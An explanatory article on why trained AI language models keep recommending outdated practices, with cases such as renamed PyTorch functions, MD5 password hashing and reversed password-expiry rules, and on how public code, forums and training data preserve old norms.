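# Outdated practices and standards in trained AI models

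## What an outdated norm in a model is

An AI language model learns from text, nearly all of it written before any given conversation with the model. Much of that text gives advice or, like program code, shows a way of doing something, and some of it has since gone out of date. Programmers rename library functions, standards agencies withdraw rules, and medical societies revise guidelines, but a model trained on the older text can keep recommending the older practice.

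An *outdated norm* is a practice or standard that people accepted when the training text was written and have since replaced, withdrawn or reversed. Advice that was already bad when it was written is an ordinary mistake, not an outdated norm. Old code is not outdated in this sense if the user is running the old software it suits. Norms also belong to particular groups, such as a team of programmers or a government agency, so a practice that is obsolete in one group may still be required in another.

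### How text becomes advice

The *training corpus* is all the text on which a developer trains a model, including web pages, books, forum threads and public code. The model learns by *next-token prediction*. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a short run of characters) that might come next, and training adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), a study of students programming with an AI assistant, gives the example of `int main(int argc, char *`, a standard opening in the language C. A model will very likely continue it with `argv`, because so many C programs do. The model then adds that token to the text and predicts again, and it can write a whole function this way. A continuation becomes probable because people often wrote it in similar places, and nothing in the procedure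 marks it as good practice.

Training sets a model's *weights*, the very large set of numbers it uses to compute its output. *Parametric knowledge* is stored in those weights, whereas the *prompt context* is the text the model receives when it answers, such as the user's question, the conversation so far, and any attached files. *Retrieval* means fetching current documents and adding them to the prompt, without changing the weights. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date when its training data ends, according to its developer.

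### Changed facts and changed norms

Suppose a country elects a new president a month after a model's cutoff, and the model names the predecessor when asked who holds the office. This is the familiar way for a model to be out of date, and it is fairly easy to catch because the question has one right answer and anyone can use a newspaper to confirm that the model's answer is false.

A norm concerns what one ought to do, so an answer that follows an outdated norm may not contain a false sentence. A line of code isn't true or false, and a password policy is a set of instructions. Outdated code often still runs, so it passes a test that checks only whether the program works. Outdated answers also read well, because competent people wrote the originals, sometimes as official text. A user who looks for a second opinion will find many pages that recommend the same practice, quite possibly the ones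 the model was trained on.

The line between outdated facts and outdated norms is not perfectly sharp. A model can learn the fact that an agency issued new guidelines in a given month, but it may not follow those guidelines when someone asks it to draft a policy.

### A renamed function

Programmers usually rely on *libraries* of ready-made code. They access a library through its *API*, the named functions it offers to other programs. When a library's maintainers want to retire a function, they usually *deprecate* it first, which means they leave it working but tell people to stop using it, and generally name a replacement.

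*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, to show how quickly function names can change. In August 2019, PyTorch 1.2 deprecated `torch.gels`, a function for solving least-squares problems, in favour of `torch.lstsq`. In June 2021, PyTorch 1.9 deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

The 2019 change only renamed `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq`. PyTorch's *Rename gels to lstsq (#23460)* kept the old name as an alias, with a warning to discourage its use, and PyTorch's *Remove deprecated torch.gels (#26480)* later removed the alias. The 2021 change replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The documentation for the old function, PyTorch's *torch.lstsq*, warns that the replacement takes its two arguments in the opposite order and returns different values alongside the solution. Code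 that used `torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]` should now use `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`.

The update requires learning the new argument order as well as the new name. A programmer or model that learned only the name would write `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`. This call will generally run without an error because both matrices in a least-squares problem have the same number of rows, but it solves a different problem from the intended one.

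PyTorch deprecated `torch.lstsq` in 2021 but did not remove it until version 1.13. The developers' note on the 2021 change, *Deprecate torch.lstsq (#57743)*, explains that the function would keep working and warn once when called. In the releases in between, code that used it could still give correct answers, with only a one-line warning that a busy person might not read.

A model that always gave the newest function name would also fail some users, because whether a call is outdated depends on which version the user has installed. In the forum thread *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, a user reports an error saying that PyTorch has no function called `lstsq`. The reply explains that the function arrived in version 1.2.0, so the user needs a newer release. The older name would have been the right one on that user's machine.

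### A tightened standard

If a website stores its users' passwords as plain text, a thief who copies the file gets all of them. Sites therefore store a *hash* of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The *Password Storage Cheat Sheet*, a guide for programmers, describes how a thief with the file can still guess passwords by hashing a likely candidate, such as "password", comparing the result with the stolen hash, and moving on to the next candidate. Sites add a *salt*, a random string, to each password before hashing it, which forces the thief to attack the accounts one at a time. The remaining defence is to make each guess slow.

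MD5 is a fast, general-purpose hash function that programmers once used widely for passwords. Sandoval and colleagues use it as their example of how models learn insecure habits. They explain that cryptographers have broken MD5 and nobody should use it any more, but public repositories still contain code examples with it, so models learn to suggest it. They were writing about the assistants of 2022, but the mechanism applies to any model that trains on the same repositories.

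A better tool has existed since June 1997, when Niels Provos and David Mazières released bcrypt, a hash function they created specifically for passwords. Its new feature was an adjustable cost factor, which a site can raise as computers get faster. According to *Bcrypt at 25* (Provos, 2023), a machine with graphics processors could try 45.4 billion MD5 hashes a second in 2018, but only 47.2 thousand bcrypt hashes at a cost factor of 5. At those speeds, a thief could try all of the roughly 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters in under five seconds with MD5 and in about 51 days with bcrypt. Each step up in the cost factor doubles the work, so at 12, the setting that the *Cheat Sheet* generally recommends, the same search would take nearly 18 years.

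SHA-256 is a general-purpose hash function like MD5, but without MD5's known cryptographic breaks. "MD5 is broken, use SHA-256" is sound advice for many jobs, such as checking that nobody has tampered with a file. It is bad advice for storing passwords, because SHA-256 is fast too. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025), the current US standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires sites to salt passwords and hash them with a scheme that takes a cost factor as an input, which plain SHA-256 does not. A model that replaces MD5 with SHA-256 in a login system still falls short of the current standard, but its answer looks modern to anyone who remembers only that MD5 is bad.

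Advice can name the right method but give an outdated setting for it. PBKDF2, another accepted method, slows an attacker down by repeating an ordinary hash many times. A copy of the *Password Storage Cheat Sheet* that is still online recommends at least 10,000 repetitions. *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing*, an industry guide, gives 600,000 as the November 2026 recommendation for PBKDF2 with SHA-256. The same guide notes that bcrypt is not approved under the federal cryptography rules that bind government bodies and some hospitals and banks. That leaves them with PBKDF2, so "use bcrypt" is wrong for them even though it is good general advice.

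### A reversed rule

For decades security officers made people change their passwords on a schedule. *Password Usage* (1985), a federal standard from the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST), set a maximum password lifetime of one year. The rationale was that someone might steal a password unnoticed, and a new, wholly independent password would end the thief's access. In 2003 Bill Burr of NIST wrote the guidance that spread the rule to ordinary offices. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that this guidance called for a mixture of character types and a change every 90 days.

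The argument depended on the new password being independent of the old one, but most people made the same predictable changes, such as swapping a single digit, according to CTV News' *The man behind those annoying password rules now says he was wrong*. A thief who had the old password could often guess the new one. By 2017, Burr regretted much of the advice, and NIST had reversed its rule and advised sites not to require periodic changes.

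In the current edition, finalized on 31 July 2025, NIST goes further and states that sites "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". Under NIST's definitions, "should not" discourages a practice without prohibiting it, while "shall not" allows no deviation from anyone who claims to conform. Periodic changes were thus first recommended, then discouraged, and then forbidden, and a model can still reflect either of the earlier positions. As in the 1985 standard, a site must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

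The old rule also survives in places where readers would not think to doubt it. The federal government withdrew the National Bureau of Standards document, FIPS 112, on 8 February 2005. Yet *What is a FIPS112-compliant password?*, an undated help page from the security vendor IdenTrust, says that a compliant password "requires" a maximum life of one year, with a change every three months where practical. This may be a fair account of what compliance with FIPS 112 means, but it has been out of date as advice since NIST turned against scheduled changes in 2017. Training on the page exposes a model to the rule stated confidently in the present tense.

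However, some pages that recommend scheduled password changes are not outdated. The Queensland Government's *Reducing password frustration for Queensland public servants*, also undated, draws on NIST for its recommendations, but the state's guidance has users change their passwords after a set period, and the page suggests that 12 months may be suitable. While that guidance stands, a Queensland agency asking about its own obligations needs a different answer from an American one.

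### Three ways to get it wrong

Outdated advice of the same wording can have quite different causes.

In the simplest case, the norm changed after the model's cutoff. Training data that ended in the spring of 2025 cannot include the final NIST text of that July. It may include something close, since NIST published drafts in December 2022 and August 2024, as Temoshok and colleagues record. But the data could not show whether the draft wording would become the rule. The final text has to be supplied in the prompt or through further training.

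In other cases the training data includes the change, but examples of the old practice outnumber mentions of it. `torch.gels` was deprecated in 2019, so any recent model has been trained on years of later text. But that text also includes old code, and a deprecation notice may appear in a handful of places while the deprecated call appears in thousands. Wang and colleagues tested seven models on code completion and found that all of them had trouble with deprecated functions. They attribute this to the old calls in the training data and to the models' lack of any knowledge of the deprecation when they write the code. A later cutoff won't necessarily fix the problem, because a newer corpus still contains the old examples.

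In the remaining kind of failure, the model can state the new rule but does not apply it. For example, it may answer that a company should not make its staff change their passwords every 90 days, and even cite NIST, but still include that requirement when asked to draft the company's security policy, because security policies in its training data so often have one. The large number of old examples may well cause this failure too, but a test with only direct questions about the rule will miss it. Detecting it takes both a direct question and a task in which the rule matters but isn't mentioned. A model that fails both probably lacks the new norm or holds it too weakly to state it, and comparing the date of the change with the model's training cutoff helps to tell which.

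## How old practice stays in public code and forums

When a library's maintainers deprecate a function, existing programs keep calling it until someone edits them, and usually nobody does. Most of the forum answers and copied examples that taught people the function don't change either. A model trained on public text can therefore learn a practice years after experts gave it up.

### Programs that nobody updates

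Developers of ten open-source Android apps upgraded only 22% of outdated API uses, according to a 2013 study cited by Wang and colleagues. McDonnell, Ray and Kim (2023) revisited the study ten years later in a talk, *An Empirical Study of API Stability and Adoption in the Android Ecosystem*. They had matched the apps' change histories from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, against versions 3 to 15 of the Android API. Android was then changing at a rate of 115 API updates a month. On average, 28% of the apps' references to Android functions were out of date, and half of those outdated references lagged by 16 months or more. When developers did move to the newer function, the median delay was 14 months.

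Some of the outdated code was written after the deprecation, so a recent date on a file doesn't guarantee that the practice in it is recent. In an example from the talk, Android deprecated the function `setButton2` in October 2009, and in December of that year an app's developer committed code that used it.

The 22% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is a simple average over ten apps, whose individual figures range from 0% (for two of them) to 45%. The method also did not account for apps that support several Android versions at once, which matters a good deal.

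A much larger study supports the same conclusion, though. In *To react, or not to react*, Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2019) report that Java's designers noticed programmers ignoring deprecation warnings and continuing to use the old features. Sawant and colleagues examined data from 297,254 GitHub projects, with about 1.3 billion method calls, and found that programmers usually did not react to a deprecation. Projects also keep outdated versions of whole libraries. Salza, Palomba and Di Nucci found that mobile developers rarely update the libraries they use, and that when they do, it is mostly to avoid bugs or to stay compatible with a new Android release.

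Leaving old code alone can be reasonable, because editing it takes time and may break something. In seven of the eight apps for which McDonnell and colleagues give figures, bugs correlated more strongly with API updates than with other changes, although they caution that this doesn't show the updates caused the bugs. The old call also often still works, and a programmer who never gets an error has little reason to look for a replacement. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) traces 830 pairs of old and new APIs in 33 libraries and finds that compatibility mechanisms can keep an old call running even after its original definition is gone.

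Developers who want to stop using a deprecated API sometimes have no recommended replacement. In *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026) examined 1,000 deprecated Android APIs and found that 14% had none, while another 28% had two or three. Clear documentation seems to help. According to *Towards Understanding Android APIs* (2026), an earlier study of 300,000 apps found that developers were more willing to write alternatives to incompatible functions when Android officially recommended a replacement.

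### Updated programs that keep the old call

Even a careful update can leave the old call where it was. Mahmud and colleagues also collected 4,336 real updates from GitHub to see what developers do when they migrate. An app usually has to run on old phones as well as new ones, and the new function doesn't exist on the old ones. Developers therefore commonly check which version of Android the phone is running and keep both calls. Android's time picker, for instance, replaced `getCurrentHour()` with `getHour()`, which takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of value. An update in the usual pattern looks like this:

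```java
if (Build.VERSION.SDK_INT >= 23) {
    hour = picker.getHour();
} else {
    hour = picker.getCurrentHour();
}
```

This is the easiest kind of migration, and it accounted for about a third of the replacements in the sample. Both calls are correct where they are used, but the file now contains one example each of the old and new names, and will keep both until the developer stops supporting the older phones.

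The pattern also complicates the 22% figure, because some of the uses that McDonnell and colleagues counted as never upgraded may have been the "else" branch of an app whose developer had made no mistake. This correction is important for judging developers but matters less for judging the text that models learn from, which contains the old call as an example whatever the reason for keeping it.

### Versions held back on purpose

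A program's *dependencies* are the outside libraries it needs. Its developers can let each library update automatically or *pin* it to an exact version. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) notes that many people consider pinning good security practice because it limits exposure to malicious updates. If an attacker slips harmful code into a library's next release, a project pinned to the current one won't pick it up.

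The drawback is that pinned versions become outdated. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) covers pins to the 500 most popular libraries in Maven, a system for distributing Java libraries. Over 60% of the packages in the study had at least one direct pin to a version that was not the newest available when the package was released. The median such pin was 370 days and seven versions behind. One package, for example, pinned version 2.10.0 of a widely used library when 2.11.0 was already out.

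An outdated version pin is weaker evidence of old practice than an outdated call, because a library can go through seven releases without changing anything that a particular caller uses. But the pin ties developers to the API of the pinned version. If a later release added a replacement function, they can't use it, so the old function is the correct choice even in code they write today. Anyone who copies that code into a project with the current library will be using the old function even though the replacement is available.

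### Forum answers that nobody revises

Programmers also learn from each other's explanations, and for years the main place to find these was Stack Overflow, a site where people ask and answer programming questions. The person who asked can mark one answer as *accepted*, and that answer usually appears directly under the question.

In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied what happens after a reader points out that an answer is out of date. They searched the comments under answers for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date", and excluded threads in which the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since those threads might be about something obsolete. That left 52,177 answers with their comments. They checked 669 by hand and found that the method was right about 75% of the time. They then read 669 answers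 that they had confirmed to be obsolete. Users had updated 20.5% of them and had added a new answer in 6.3% of cases, on average 118 days after the comment. In the whole collection, they found no case in which the asker had moved the "accepted" mark to a different answer.

These were the favourable cases, since each answer had a public comment saying what was wrong. Answers that nobody flagged presumably fare worse. Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in answers that cite RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet's protocols work. Newer RFCs regularly replace older ones, and an official list records the replacements, so outdated citations can be found without relying on readers' comments. Of 10,793 answers citing an RFC that had since become obsolete, users had updated 611, or 5.7%, to the new one. An answer with an old citation may still give good advice if the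 new RFC kept the relevant rule, so this is a count of outdated references rather than wrong answers.

Of the flagged answers, 58.4% drew their comment within 24 hours of posting, so they were probably obsolete from the start rather than outdated by age. By the definition used earlier, such an answer was an ordinary mistake when posted, but the practice had often been acceptable once, and the answerer was passing on what they had learned. One answer recommended SoapFormatter for saving data in Microsoft's .NET system. Three minutes later, a commenter replied that it was obsolete and recommended BinaryFormatter. Microsoft has since retired BinaryFormatter as well, because it is unsafe, so a model that learned from the correction would also be out of date.

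In nearly 45% of cases the comments contained a solution, but the answer above them often stayed the same. A training corpus that kept the answers and dropped the comments would lose the correction. The original answerers noticed the problem in only 24.3% of cases, and some did not want to keep checking. One user wrote in a discussion of the issue, "I don't want to have to regularly rework my answers."

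Deleting the obsolete answers would not be a good remedy, because Zhang and colleagues judged that people with older software could still use 63.8% of them. However, many answers omit the version they apply to.

### Snippets cut off from later fixes

Code in Stack Overflow answers is often copied from elsewhere, such as an open-source project. The copy is not updated along with the original, so when the project's developers fix a bug, the bug remains in the answer.

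A Stack Overflow answer from April 2009, for instance, uses a function from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, to turn a file size into readable text. In February 2013 Hadoop's developers rewrote the function to remove a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of operations that run at the same time. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2018) reports that the answer still had the old version in October 2017.

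"Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow" compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with the code of 111 open-source projects. Matching text doesn't prove copying, because programmers write a lot of boilerplate Java in much the same way. The study therefore included a manual check of 2,289 candidate pairs for signs of copying, such as an answerer's remark that the code was "borrowed" from a named project. It found strong evidence that 153 snippets had been copied from a project to the forum, and 100 of these no longer matched the project's latest version. In May 2018, 99 of the 100 were still in accepted answers, and only six had a comment warning of a problem. Newer answers had appeared in 34 of the threads, but only five had an answer with more votes than the outdated one.

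"Outdated" is meant broadly here. In 64 of the 100 cases, the project's developers had only improved or extended the code, and 15 changes involved deprecated or dead code. Ten snippets contained bugs that the projects had since fixed, and Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues call these ten harmful to reuse.

There is little evidence that the snippets spread from Stack Overflow into other people's software. A search of 130,719 Java projects on GitHub found 47 exact copies of outdated snippets outside the original projects, 12 of them buggy. Of the 47, 32 had very likely come directly from the source project, as whole files with their licence notices attached. Another 13 had no sign of where they came from, and the remaining two credited Stack Overflow, but for other posts with the same code. The faulty Hadoop function had reached two popular projects, though nobody could establish how. When Ragkhitwetsagul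 and colleagues reported it, one project's developers wrote their own fix, and the other's deleted the function after finding that nothing used it.

The study concluded that the damage from outdated snippets was not high, but it examined whether Stack Overflow harms other software. A model trained on both Stack Overflow and GitHub would learn from every surviving copy, whether the code was copied from the forum to GitHub or from GitHub to the forum.

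Some snippets do get fixed. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier studies of security on Stack Overflow with newer data and got significantly different results for four. One of the six had looked for known kinds of weakness in C and C++ snippets, using data from December 2018. One of its example snippets, from January 2013, still had three unfixed weaknesses in that data. Someone had fixed two of them by July 2020, so the later data would have given a model a better version to train on.

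The overall picture did not improve, however. In the original study, 69% of the weak snippets had never been revised. In the newer data, from June 2022, the share was 80.6%, and the number of weak snippets had risen from 11,748 to 30,254. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the program that detects weaknesses, which may explain part of the increase. The two studies of misused cryptography in Java gave much the same results as before. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people have the expertise to spot and fix such errors.

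Warnings were also more common than repairs across the whole site. About 3.1 million posts had received a comment about security, but only 98,139 of these, or 3%, had also received an edit whose description mentioned security. The true number of repairs is certainly higher, since most edits had no description.

### From public text to training data

None of these researchers examined a training corpus. Most AI developers don't publish theirs, so researchers have to use a practice's frequency in public code and forums as a proxy for its frequency in the training data. The counts of old and new calls that Wang and colleagues gathered for their tests are also a proxy. This approach is reasonable, since Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, point to strong evidence that AI developers draw heavily on archives of GitHub.

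Public code can also be a misleading guide to what a model was trained on, as results from Twist and colleagues suggest. They gave eight models programming tasks that did not name a language, and the models used Python for at least 90% of the tasks. Yet Python did not have the most contributors of any language on GitHub until 2024. An even sample of GitHub should have produced more varied answers, so Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favour Python when they choose training data or in later stages of training. Developers could also make old practice rarer in the training data than it is in public sources, by filtering out old repositories or giving official documentation extra weight.

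The studies show that old practice is common in public code and forums and that ordinary maintenance removes it slowly. They don't measure the ratio of old to new examples in any particular model's training data, or how often that model will repeat the old ones. Several also rely on old data. The Android figures are from 2013, and much of the Stack Overflow data is from 2018 or earlier.

### From models back to code

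Programmers now publish code that models wrote, and developers can train later models on it. If models tend to use the practices that were most common in their training data, their output adds more examples of those practices, and the next model may use them even more often.

Twist and colleagues found that the eight models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, tended to choose older libraries. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for a web server in Python, without specifying a library. Flask, which dates from 2010, appeared in 88% of the responses, and FastAPI, a 2018 library that had been gaining popularity much faster, appeared in 9%. For data tasks, the models often used pandas, also from 2010, and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. However, one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose FastAPI more often than Flask.

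Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The median age of the external libraries in the answers was 95 months, or nearly eight years. The questions dated from 2018 to 2023, which may have biased the answers towards established libraries.

A library can be old without being outdated. Pandas is still widely used and its maintainers still improve it, and Latendresse and colleagues found that the libraries the models chose were generally well maintained. Twist and colleagues judged momentum by the growth in GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and a library can gain stars quickly without being the better choice. These results show a preference for the familiar, which would do harm where the familiar option is a deprecated function or an unsafe habit.

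Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for projects where speed mattered, and compared the rankings with the code the models wrote. The models' top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of 40 cases, which fits the gap described earlier between stating a rule and applying it.

The feedback loop has so far been argued for but not measured. Twist and colleagues warn that small preferences could compound as models write a growing share of the world's code, but they did not follow any preference from one generation of models to the next. They also cite early evidence against such compounding.

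That evidence concerns *coding agents*, AI systems that do programming tasks on their own, reading a project's files and running its tools. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, that five such agents submitted to 1,832 GitHub repositories. The agents imported 3,988 outside libraries, whereas each model in the earlier experiment used fewer than 40 across several hundred small tasks. The agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of pull requests, and they specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added. An earlier estimate found that models mention versions about 9% of the time in ordinary conversations about libraries, though Twist and Zhang note that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

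A project's own files evidently lead an agent away from its default choices, which should weaken the loop in established repositories. But the variety of libraries comes partly from the projects themselves, since 1,832 repositories need more kinds of library than a set of benchmark tasks does. Twist and Zhang also did not measure whether the agents' code followed current practice. They recorded whether an agent specified a version, and that version can be as outdated as the pins in Maven. Human maintainers had accepted 72.5% of the pull requests, so most of this code is now in public repositories, where developers can collect it for training. If a project's files contain many deprecated calls, an agent that follows their example will add more.

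## Why training carries old practice into the model

Next-token training rewards a model for matching the proportions of its corpus. Suppose a program has reached a point where it needs either an old call or its replacement, and that in the training text a share *q* of the programs at this point use the replacement. The model gives the replacement a probability *p*. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, so the average penalty, or *loss*, is

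−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The formula has no term for an example's date or for whether experts still approve of it. Training treats a deprecation notice elsewhere in the corpus like any other text to predict.

### A worked example

Suppose programmers follow one practice for ten years and produce 100 examples of it a year. The norm then changes, and for the next two years half of each year's 100 examples follow the new practice. The corpus now holds 1,200 examples, and only 100 of them (8.3%) show the new practice, although half of current code uses it. A model that fits this corpus perfectly gives the new practice a probability of 8.3%. A model that gave it 90% would have a loss more than seven times as high, and further training on the same text would lower that probability.

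The amount of public code also grows, which favours newer practice. If the volume doubles every year, the last two years supply three quarters of all the examples, and the new practice makes up 37.5% of the total. Its share can't pass 50% in this example however fast the volume grows, because only half of the newest code has switched. If everyone had switched at once, the new practice would have reached half of all examples after ten years at constant volume, or after one year with doubling. Slow adoption, which the Android and Java studies found, therefore matters as much as the stock of old code.

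*Decoding* is the rule for choosing each token of text from the model's probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where each piece's length is proportional to its token's probability. A model that decodes this way would use the new practice in 8.3% of its programs. *Greedy decoding* always chooses the most probable token, which reduces both the 8.3% and the 37.5% to zero.

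A setting called *temperature* can produce results in between. A temperature of 0.5, for instance, squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Odds of 1 to 11 become 1 to 121, so the new practice appears in about 0.8% of programs, or about 26% in the doubling case. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably undo a strong preference. *B-score* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, favoured 7 when picking a digit. At temperature zero it always gave its most likely answer, and at 1.5 it still chose 7 about 40% of the time.

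### Does training filter out bad answers?

Models often answer correctly even where the web is full of mistakes, but training may not favour good practice over bad. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, measured against every error that could have occurred. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the preference for correct solutions disappeared at every model size, and models favoured whichever kind of solution was more common in training. With the false rule in 60% of the examples, the model preferred it in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it preferred it in 90%.

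An outdated norm looks much more like the consistent rule than like random error, because thousands of people followed it in the same way for the same reason. The analogy is limited because Krestnikov's models are tiny by commercial standards, the text was mostly synthetic maths, and one false rule of a different design lost ground to the correct answer.

Evidence from real text supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a corpus contains both an old fact and its successor. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. They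 kept only the cases in which a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of those, the model preferred the older name when the question had no date and the newer one when it did.

Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact recovered it in only 15% to 42%. In the three larger models, the conflicts were most common for changes made in 2020 and 2021, recent enough that the new name had had little time to accumulate mentions. Hossain and colleagues tested only indirectly whether frequency was the cause, and they studied facts rather than norms. But they showed that a model can hold the newer answer and still give the older one by default.

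### Why the stated cutoff overstates currency

Users can't tell from a knowledge cutoff how much of the corpus is recent. The model in the worked example never uses the new practice under greedy decoding, even though its cutoff is today.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the *effective cutoff* to describe this gap. It is the date of the version of a source, such as Wikipedia, that best matches a model's knowledge. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. For every version, they measured each model's *perplexity*, a score that is low when the model predicts the text well. They dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and averaged the rest for each month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

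The tested models came out between 2021 and early 2024, so the dates themselves are now only of historical interest. For three models trained on the Pile collection, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in mid-2019, although its developers had included a Wikipedia copy from 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons for this. The first is that new web crawls contain old pages. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, periodically saves copies of the web, and a copy from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data predated 2023.

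The other reason is faulty *deduplication*, the step in which developers try to remove repeated documents. It missed pages that differed only in their spacing, as well as some exact copies. The developers of another dataset removed everything hosted on Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles remained on other sites. Old text could therefore appear several times, while the recent Wikipedia copy usually appeared once. Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately included its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and a model trained on a deduplicated version had an earlier effective cutoff.

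The pattern persisted in somewhat later models. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families and got dates three to five years before the end of their training data. They also tried a grammar test, which finds the year at which a model switches from "was" to "is" or "will" after a phrase like "In 2022 there". Across 13 models, this came within about ten months of the true end of the data on average. A model can therefore use tenses that fit roughly the right year while its knowledge of Wikipedia matches much older pages.

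Perplexity tests need access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find when answer quality dropped. Several models had two drops. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 is close to the second drop but gives no sign of the first. Pęzik and colleagues think the two drops may reflect separate phases of training.

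Newer models do better on this kind of test. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about financial facts that first became public in a given month to find the month in which accuracy reached its lower level.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected drop or boundary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | January 2023 and March 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
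| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

A stated cutoff can also be earlier than the real one, as with GPT-6 Astra. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had warned that a model may have information about events a few months after its official cutoff. Some developers now publish more careful dates. Anthropic gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a cutoff of February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for its training data as a whole, and Google reports a limit of January 2025 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in some domains.

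These results are reassuring about new facts, but less so about norms. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, so its stated cutoff is the month when its knowledge had largely run out. The questions also favour the model, because an interest-rate decision belongs to one month and the corpus does not contain ten years of earlier answers to the same question, as it does for a replaced practice. A model could know most of the financial news of early 2026 and still write code in the style of 2019.

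### How old surroundings bring out the old style

Whether a model follows old or new practice depends on how common each is in similar contexts, not in the whole corpus. In the public code that Wang and colleagues sampled, 19,103 functions used the newer API and 9,022 used the deprecated one. Yet when the models had to continue code from functions that used the deprecated API, 70% to 90% of the completions containing either call used the deprecated one. When the code came from functions that used the newer API, the figure was 9% to 18%. Probabilities measured inside six of the models were consistent with this.

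The cue can be indirect, since the prompts stopped before the call itself. Wang and colleagues compared the names of variables and functions in the two groups and found an average overlap of only 27%. Older code tends to appear alongside other older code, and the model has learned which calls occur together. Someone who maintains an old program therefore gets more old suggestions than someone who starts a new one, even with the same model.

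Wording in ordinary prose can presumably do the same. A request for a "password expiry clause", for instance, uses the vocabulary of the older policies that had one. The same mechanism explains the effect of a date in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, where it helps the user.

Code in the prompt can also override what a model learned in training. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 17 helper functions whose arguments had changed in real Python projects and showed two models the old version without saying that it was old. One model wrote a call that fitted the old version in 15 cases, and the other in 13. When shown neither version, the models wrote no such calls, though they rarely wrote correct ones either. The sample is small, and the prompts told the models to use the code they were shown, so Weng and colleagues treat the result as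 an upper bound.

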